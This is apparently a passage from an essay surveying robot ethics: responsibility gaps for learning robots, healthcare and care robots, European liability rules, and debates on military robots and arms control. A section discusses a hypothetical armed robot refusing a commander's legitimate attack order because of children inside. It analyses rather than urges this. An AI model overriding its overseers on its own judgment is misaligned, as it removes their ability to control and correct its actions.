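This does not make a learning robot more dangerous than a person. A hospital cannot prove that a new nurse will act well in every future case either, so it relies on exams and a trial period. But a maker who promises that a learning robot will always act well is misleading the buyer, because the maker cannot prove it.

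### Responsibility without full control

The philosopher Andreas Matthias had drawn a stronger conclusion in 2004. Programmers, manufacturers and users may be unable to predict what a learning robot will do, so they do not fully control it. Since people are responsible only for what they control, none of them is responsible for the damage it causes. Nobody else is responsible either, and Matthias called this a "responsibility gap".

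Marino and Tamburrini accept that control is limited but deny that all responsibility depends on it. Moral blame may require control, but the law has long held people liable for damage whose causes nobody could trace clearly. Parents sometimes have to pay for damage their children cause, if they have failed to educate or supervise them. Pet owners and factory owners are in a similar position. Producers have to pay even when their connection to the damage is looser, under the principle *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, or whoever takes the profits also bears the losses. The task in such cases is to decide what damage a society can tolerate and who should compensate the victims.

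In a hospital, these models could lead to different results. If the law treats the hospital like a parent, the hospital pays only if it has supervised the robot badly. If the law treats the manufacturer as a producer who profits, the manufacturer pays however careful it has been. Marino and Tamburrini do not choose between the two. They want engineers and their professional organisations to assess the risks and help write the rules together with wider groups, because who benefits from learning robots and who gets access to them are not technical questions. They also warn against underestimating the novelty, since a robot that learns, plans and guesses what its user wants can deal with people in ways that no pet can.

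Their reply concerns compensation, but a family that has received money may still ask whether anyone did wrong. Sometimes someone did, even though nobody could have predicted the robot's error, because the hospital and the manufacturer chose to put the robot next to patients. The family can blame them if they knew how little their tests had covered and still let it handle dangerous drugs. If they took every reasonable precaution, perhaps nobody is to blame, as can happen when a new medicine causes harm. In that case Matthias's gap is real, but much smaller than he thought.

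### Surgery, rehabilitation and care

According to its abstract, *Ethical reflections on healthcare robotics* (Datteri and Tamburrini, 2009) surveys robots for surgery, diagnosis, rehabilitation, prosthetics, and assistance to disabled and elderly people. It groups the ethical problems under human physical and mental integrity, human autonomy, responsibility, and fair access to medical resources.

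Nagenborg, Capurro and colleagues (2008), in *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe*, report that German patients sued over Robodoc, a surgical robot, after it became known that operations with it were riskier. In June 2006 the Federal Court of Justice finally rejected a claim for compensation but pointed to a lack of information. The case concerns integrity because the extra risk threatened the patients' bodies, and autonomy because the missing information took away a choice, which wrongs even a patient whose operation went well.

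The literature on robots that assist old people has become very large. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, analysed 248 publications from a search in early 2023 and sorted the findings into opportunities, hazards and unsettled questions. Many items appear as both opportunities and hazards. A robot may help someone keep an independent way of life, or it may make that person more dependent in everyday tasks. On fairness, some authors praise robots for behaving the same way whatever a patient's age, race or gender, while others point out that a robot that works by sound shuts out people with impaired hearing or speech. The review lists these arguments without weighing them, so it does not settle whether a nursing home should buy a robot. Seventeen years after Datteri and Tamburrini's chapter, Leineweber and colleagues write that nobody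 has yet developed relevant standards for social robots in care.

Responsibility also remains difficult to assign, as a recent example similar to Asaro's drug robot shows. *Cared for But Not Cared About?*, a 2026 paper on nursing, discusses the "unlucky nurse", a scenario from the ethicist Mario Kropf. A nurse writes down a concern about a patient by hand but fails to update the electronic record, and a care robot then gives the patient a fatal medication. Part of the nurse's duty to the patient has become a duty to keep the robot's data up to date. The paper asks whether blaming the nurse takes enough account of the system's design and the conditions in the organisation. Asaro would ask the same, because a second record that a busy person can forget to update is part of the socio-technical system.

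### Capurro's questions and the European rules of 2008

In his own chapter, Capurro lists legal and moral questions and refers to six articles of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including those on human dignity, the integrity of the person, and the rights of elderly and disabled people. He asks who is responsible when "human-robot hybrid teams" produce undesired results, how to regulate AI agents that process personal data, and whether people may use bionic implants to enhance their abilities as well as to restore them. He notes that responsibility traditionally falls on single actors, a pattern that mixed teams do not fit.

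He gives no answers, but adds that even one person can be responsible on several levels: for their own well-being, towards family, friends and community, in a professional or private role, as a citizen, and as a human being. He also asks whether people can delegate responsibility and whether institutions can be morally responsible. Distinguishing the levels helps in judging the unlucky nurse, who failed in one professional duty, keeping the record, but did notice that something was wrong and wrote it down, so an inquiry into the record alone would be incomplete.

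Nagenborg, Capurro, Weber and Pingel had looked for answers in existing law. They assumed that robots are not persons and took the Charter as their frame. They found that few European rules mentioned robots but many applied to them, including the directives on product liability, general product safety, machinery and medical devices. (The EU has since replaced several of these.) The machinery directive of 2006 required makers to design machines that were safe in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and to tell users about the remaining risks. Older safety rules had tried to keep workers away from robots, and Nagenborg and colleagues doubted that the existing rules suited teams of people and robots working side by side.

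They proposed that when a robot that learns causes damage, its keeper should have to prove his or her innocence, for example by showing that he or she followed the operating instructions. The producer would then be responsible. Developers would fit a "black box" that an expert body could examine after an accident. They compared the keeper to a dog owner, who in Germany is liable for some road accidents that the dog causes only indirectly. They called the general approach "meta-regulation", in which developers and producers supervise themselves within a fixed legal framework.

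The proposal ensures that someone answers for the damage even when nobody could have predicted it, as Marino and Tamburrini wanted. But it would be hard on the nurse's hospital. The instructions presumably tell staff to keep the electronic record up to date, so the hospital could not clear itself and the producer might escape liability. The clause on foreseeable misuse supports holding the producer liable, because any designer can foresee that a nurse on a busy ward will sometimes forget. The outcome would then depend largely on whether a court regards forgetting as misuse. Self-supervision also has an obvious weakness, because the experts who read the black box would belong to a body that the producers had helped to create.

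Nagenborg and colleagues did not think people should always keep grave decisions for themselves. American courts had held in 1975 and 1981 that a pilot who fails to use the autopilot in a crisis may be negligent. By the same reasoning, a surgeon might one day have to explain a refusal to use a robot. Nagenborg and colleagues also found a loophole in the rules on medical devices. Because certification was expensive and the definition of a device was vague, companies could be tempted to use machines developed for other purposes, which might not suit the people who needed care. Asaro and Wallach reprinted the paper in their collection *Machine Ethics and Robot Ethics* (Weber, Nagenborg and colleagues, 2016).

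Replacing nurses with robots raised a different problem, because it can leave people worse off even when no accident happens. For some old or ill people, contact with a nurse is one of the last chances to talk to anyone. Nagenborg and colleagues suggested that the Charter's article on disabled people might require a special justification for nursing by machine. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, offer a way to judge such a justification. They distinguish activities done for a result from those done for their own sake. Lifting a patient out of bed is both, because it has to get the patient safely into the wheelchair and it also helps patient and carer learn to trust each other. They would allow a robot to take over the part that aims at a result, as long as it does not also take over the part that builds the relationship. That condition would be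 hard to meet on a ward that bought the robot to employ fewer nurses.

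## Military robots: the arguments for building, limiting and criticising them

Armies buy some robots to hurt people, which raises the question of whether anyone should build them as well as who is responsible for their mistakes. In *Robots in War*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) want robots that follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, wants states to limit armed vehicles by treaty. Jutta Weber examines the language people use to promise "ethical machines".

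### Research for the US Navy

The US Navy's Office of Naval Research paid for the work of Lin and colleagues at California Polytechnic State University. Lin was also at the US Naval Academy. Their chapter is a shorter version of a December 2008 report, *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008). The report defines a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. By this definition the Predator drone is a robot, because it does some of its own navigation, but a remote-controlled toy car is not.

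The US Congress wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Lin and colleagues feared such deadlines would lead to a "rush to market" and poor programming. They also noted that the Pentagon's 2007 plan for unmanned systems did not contain the word "ethics". They wanted to guide research without limiting it, and to avoid a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food. They treated public resistance as something to prevent, although some of it may be justified.

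### A robot only has to beat a soldier

Lin and colleagues take their standard from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. A robot has to behave better than human soldiers, but it need not be morally infallible. Behaving better mainly means breaking the laws of war (international law on conduct in war) and the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may use violence) less often. Robots do not get tired or afraid, and they do not avenge dead friends. They could also record and report what the soldiers around them do.

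Lin and colleagues cite a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's Office as evidence that soldiers set a low standard. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating a non-combatant unnecessarily. Fewer than half would report a team member for unethical behaviour, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life. Nearly a third had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do, despite their training.

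The survey is good evidence that soldiers could behave better, but it cannot provide a standard for robots, because the 10% is a share of soldiers, not of their encounters with civilians. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 soldiers each mistreat one civilian in a year. If each soldier meets 20 civilians in that time, one meeting in 200 involves mistreatment; if each meets 200, one in 2,000 does. A robot that mistreated one civilian in 1,000 would behave better than the soldiers in the first case and worse in the second, although the survey result would be the same.

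Self-reports also contain errors, since some soldiers will hide what they did. The answers about torture measure attitudes, which a robot does not have, and a soldier who approves of torture may still obey the law. Robots would also have different faults. A robot might never beat a prisoner but still mistake a farmer's spade for a rifle, and every robot with the same software could make the same mistake. A fair test would put soldiers and robots in comparable situations and count the wrongful deaths and injuries.

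Lin and colleagues apply a looser standard to telling combatants from civilians, writing that it may be "good enough for the moment" if a robot does this no worse than a soldier. They imagine a robot entering a building where terrorists are hiding, while a girl runs towards it after her ball. A frightened soldier might shoot her, and they think a robot may be less likely to, because it does not overreact. But the robot still has to recognise a child, and critics such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Robert Sparrow doubted that machines could make such distinctions.

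Arkin argued that a machine without an instinct for self-preservation can hold its fire. But Lin and colleagues point out that a robot may cost anything from $100,000 to millions of dollars, and that an enemy could capture and reprogram it. An army may therefore want its robots to defend themselves, which would reduce the protection for civilians.

### The robot that refuses an order

In one of the chapter's cases, a commander orders a robot to attack a house that insurgents are using. The robot's sensors, which can "see" through walls, detect many children inside. It is programmed to minimise civilian casualties, so it refuses. Lin and colleagues leave open whether the army should defer to the robot, which may have more information, or to the commander, whose order is legitimate as far as he or she knows. They also leave open who is responsible for what happens after the refusal, and whether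 human soldiers would then have more room to refuse orders too.

Part of the difficulty disappears if the robot reports what it has detected. The officer then has to decide again, and cannot plead ignorance if the children die. The case stays hard when the radio link fails or there is no time, but even then a wrong attack is harder to correct than a wrong decision to hold fire. Insurgents who escape may kill people later, but the army may get another chance to stop them, whereas the children's deaths cannot be undone. This is a reason to let a robot veto an attack but not start one.

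The word "refuses" is also misleading, because the robot is obeying the people who wrote the rule about civilians and decided that it should override a commander. Those people share the responsibility for the consequences.

That rule is hard to write. Lin and colleagues ask whether it forbids an attack only when the expected civilian deaths exceed the combatant deaths, or even when they are half as many. They also ask whether an army may kill five civilians to get one high-ranking combatant. A robot may need an exact number, which the rules of engagement do not give. An army that chose one would have to openly defend a trade-off that commanders now make case by case.

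### Blame and testing

Lin and colleagues suggest that the blame for a robot's unlawful killing might fall on anyone from the designer to the head of government, or on the robot itself. They think it may be too simple for an army to declare the commanding officer responsible, because the real fault may lie with a manufacturer or a procurement officer who let a badly tested design through. They do not choose among these candidates. Asaro's legal liability approach helps less here than in a hospital, because a civilian in a war zone would find it hard to sue a foreign army.

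Software companies often fix a program's faults after its first users find them, but a fault in an armed robot may kill someone before anyone finds it. Lin and colleagues recommend rigorous testing but admit that it cannot catch everything, because no test site is as varied as a battlefield and no single programmer knows all the code. They cite a semi-autonomous South African army cannon that malfunctioned in October 2007, killing nine of the army's own soldiers and wounding 14. They expect more such accidents, and ask whether soldiers should be told about the risk beforehand and whether consent means much for people who generally cannot refuse an order.

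A comparison of machines with soldiers has to include malfunctions like the cannon's, which a survey of how soldiers treat non-combatants does not cover. The cannon's malfunction does not prove that machines are worse, since soldiers also kill comrades by accident.

### Would robots make wars easier to start?

One objection to military robots is that a government that can fight without losing soldiers may go to war sooner. Lin and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would require armies to stop improving battlefield medicine, since that also makes war more acceptable. Taken to the extreme, it would require them to fight with primitive weapons and no armour, so that war stays horrible enough to be a last resort.

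This is a good reply to someone who thinks that making war easier is always wrong. But an objector can instead count easier wars as one harm of a weapon, to weigh against the lives it saves. Medicine and robots then look different, because a field surgeon saves people who are already wounded, and the government still has to send its soldiers into danger. Robots can remove that danger for one side while everyone else still faces it.

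Suppose a state fights one war every ten years, in which 1,000 of its soldiers and 10,000 other people die. Robots then cut its losses to 100 soldiers per war, but it goes to war twice as often. Over ten years, 200 of its soldiers die instead of 1,000, and 20,000 other people die instead of 10,000. The state's voters might well see this as progress because fewer of their own soldiers die.

Whether robots would have such an effect depends on how governments behave, and Lin and colleagues offer no evidence about that. They add that a nation that gave up advanced robots would be at a disadvantage if others kept them. That is a reason not to give them up unilaterally, but a treaty would bind rivals too. Lin and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they discuss how such weapons spread. In their view, every nation considers itself moral enough to develop the weapons first, and solving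 this problem would probably require new treaties.

### Ethicists as cover, and a moratorium

Sharkey warned that armed forces might point to the ethicists working on robots as an excuse to go ahead without reducing the risks. Lin and colleagues reply that armed forces benefit from taking ethics seriously, that their spending on such research reflects their commitment, and that people would notice if they ignored the experts. They concede that people might already have been harmed by then.

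Spending on ethics research is poor evidence that a military takes ethics seriously, because one that only wanted to look ethical would pay for it too. Better evidence would be a robot that the Navy had changed or cancelled on ethical advice, but Lin and colleagues name none. The Navy's funding does not make their arguments wrong, and they published a long list of objections to what the Navy was doing.

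They reject a moratorium on research because many of the problems do not seem imminent enough to them, and because they think ethicists can study the problems while engineers continue their work. The point about imminence is hard to reconcile with the deadlines set by Congress, or with their own view that the technology for fully autonomous robots was "near but not quite in hand". They also say that caution conflicts with the outlook of military planners, which may make a moratorium hard to get without making it a bad idea.

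### Altmann's case for limits

Altmann asks what happens when many states own armed machines. In a 2010 interview, *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control*, he refers to his chapter for more on how such machines could undermine existing treaties. In the interview and a 2013 article, he argues for preventive arms control on two main grounds: stability between states and the laws of war.

In the 2013 article he imagines a crisis in which two fleets of armed uninhabited vehicles watch each other at close range. A coordinated first attack could destroy much of the other fleet, so each side has a reason to shoot at the first sign of an attack, even a false one. If both fleets act autonomously, a war could begin before any person has decided to start one. Arkin's standard does not address this danger, because the two fleets could start a war that neither government wanted even if every robot obeyed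 the laws of war in each attack.

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to keep harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain. In 2010 Altmann thought that computers would be unable to judge this as well as a capable commander for another one or two decades, or until 2030 at the longer estimate. He pointed to fifty years of slow progress and to RoboCup, a robot football competition whose organisers hoped to beat the human world champions by the middle of the century. But football is a weak guide, because a machine may learn to recognise a rifle long before it has the physical skill to beat human players.

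Altmann also wrote that if robots consistently did better than people, one could argue that the law and ethics of war required replacing soldiers. So he accepted Arkin's comparison in principle, but wanted proof first. He added that machines at or beyond the human level could threaten humanity's existence, and that a general ban on developing them might be rational.

Drones under human control worried Altmann too. An armed drone can only shoot, whereas soldiers on the ground can check identities, search for weapons or arrest someone. But he did not blame distance for every civilian death. In the 2009 NATO air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, the commander seems to have turned down the pilots' offers to fly over first and scare people away. He thought armed drones would probably have made no difference there.

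In 2013 Altmann preferred a ban on all new armed uninhabited vehicles, but did not expect the United States, Britain or Israel to agree to one soon. His fallback had several parts:

- a rule that a human must decide on each single release of a weapon
- bans on new uninhabited carriers for nuclear weapons and on all weapons in space
- a ban, with few exceptions, on vehicles smaller than about 20 to 50 centimetres, armed or not, because terrorists could use them and inspectors could hardly check them
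- limits on the number of larger armed vehicles that people steer remotely

The numerical limits follow the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. According to a summary by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which Altmann helped to found, he argues that other regions need similar limits if states cannot ban armed uninhabited vehicles outright. The treaty's definitions do not depend on whether anyone is on board. Read literally, they count a small armed drone as a combat aircraft, so a state at its limit would have to give up a fighter jet to get one. But a battle tank must weigh at least 16.5 tonnes, so the limit does not cover small armed ground robots. The model has not lasted well, because Russia suspended the treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023.

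Inspectors would check the numerical limits by visiting bases, test sites and training grounds. They could look for bomb bays and mounting points under the wings. Autonomy is harder to inspect because an army could switch it on by changing the software. Altmann therefore wanted armies to record all sensor, communication and control data around each attack and give the records to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which would check that a human had made the decision.

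This check might deter some unlawful attacks, though the attacker keeps the records and could falsify them. It does less for stability, because a state that fears an imminent surprise attack gains little from a later inspection. British Pugwash's *Armed robots and military nanotechnology* (2010), notes from a talk Altmann gave in London, records his view that many states, including the United States, might resist intrusive monitoring.

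A further difficulty is that some existing weapons already fire without human approval. Lin and colleagues mention the US Navy's Phalanx, a gun system that shoots at incoming missiles, and argue that a well-tested program for identifying targets could replace a person looking at them. Altmann would exempt older automatic weapons for the close defence of ships, where targets are easy to recognise and people react too slowly. The exemption is sensible, but people will also react too slowly to new weapons, and armies will ask for more exemptions on the same grounds.

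Sparrow's *Predators or plowshares* (2009) argues that the military advantages of robotic weapons are not a reason to give up on treaties, because the case for arms control matters most when people are tempted to build them.

### Weber on "ethical machines"

The title of Weber's chapter suggests that she treats "ethical machines" as rhetoric. The abstract of her related 2010 work, *Armchair Warfare 'on Terrorism'*, makes her criticism clearer. Some Western forces and the CIA said that robots kept their own people from being killed, while non-governmental organisations pointed to rising civilian deaths. She asks whether robots, targeted assassinations and warfare through computer networks together weaken international humanitarian law (the laws of war).

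Drones may make each strike more precise and still lead to more civilian deaths in total if armies carry out many more strikes. A promise that a robot will behave ethically in a single attack does not address that total.

In *Robots in War*, Lin and colleagues say that engineers need not build a truly "ethical" robot, only one that complies with the law or acts ethically in limited situations. Yet they also write that robots could conduct war "more ethically" than soldiers. This gives some support to a worry about rhetoric, because someone who hears only the second phrase may think the machine has a conscience, when its makers have promised only that it will follow rules.

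In the more recent article *»A Carefully Constructed Machine of Violence«*, Weber writes that the debate long concentrated on autonomous weapons and "meaningful human control" and paid little attention to military data analysis and AI. The article's keywords include Lavender, an Israeli army targeting system. Such systems are a problem for Altmann's rule. If software chooses the targets and an officer confirms each one within seconds, a human has formally decided on every attack. The rule would also have to specify how much time and information the officer needs.

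### From four founders to Geneva

Altmann and Asaro founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 with Sharkey and Sparrow. In their founding statement, which Altmann quotes in the interview, they asked states to discuss a ban on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems. They also proposed limits on the range and weapons of remotely controlled systems. Lin and colleagues had thanked Asaro, Sharkey and Sparrow for their advice on the Navy report, so the two sides knew each other's arguments.

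In 2010 few governments had responded, and most researchers in robotics and AI had not taken up the problem. Altmann hoped that "a new robot-ethics book", meaning *Ethics and Robotics* and its three military chapters, would help change this.

On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed to work on new rules within two years. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules for weapons that can identify and attack targets with varying degrees of autonomy. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement does not settle whether the rules will be legally binding. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) also describes a majority in favour of a binding agreement and reluctance among countries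 that have the technology. Altmann said in 2010 that the important arms producers would need to agree on mutual limits. Without those producers, a treaty would mostly bind states that do not have the weapons.
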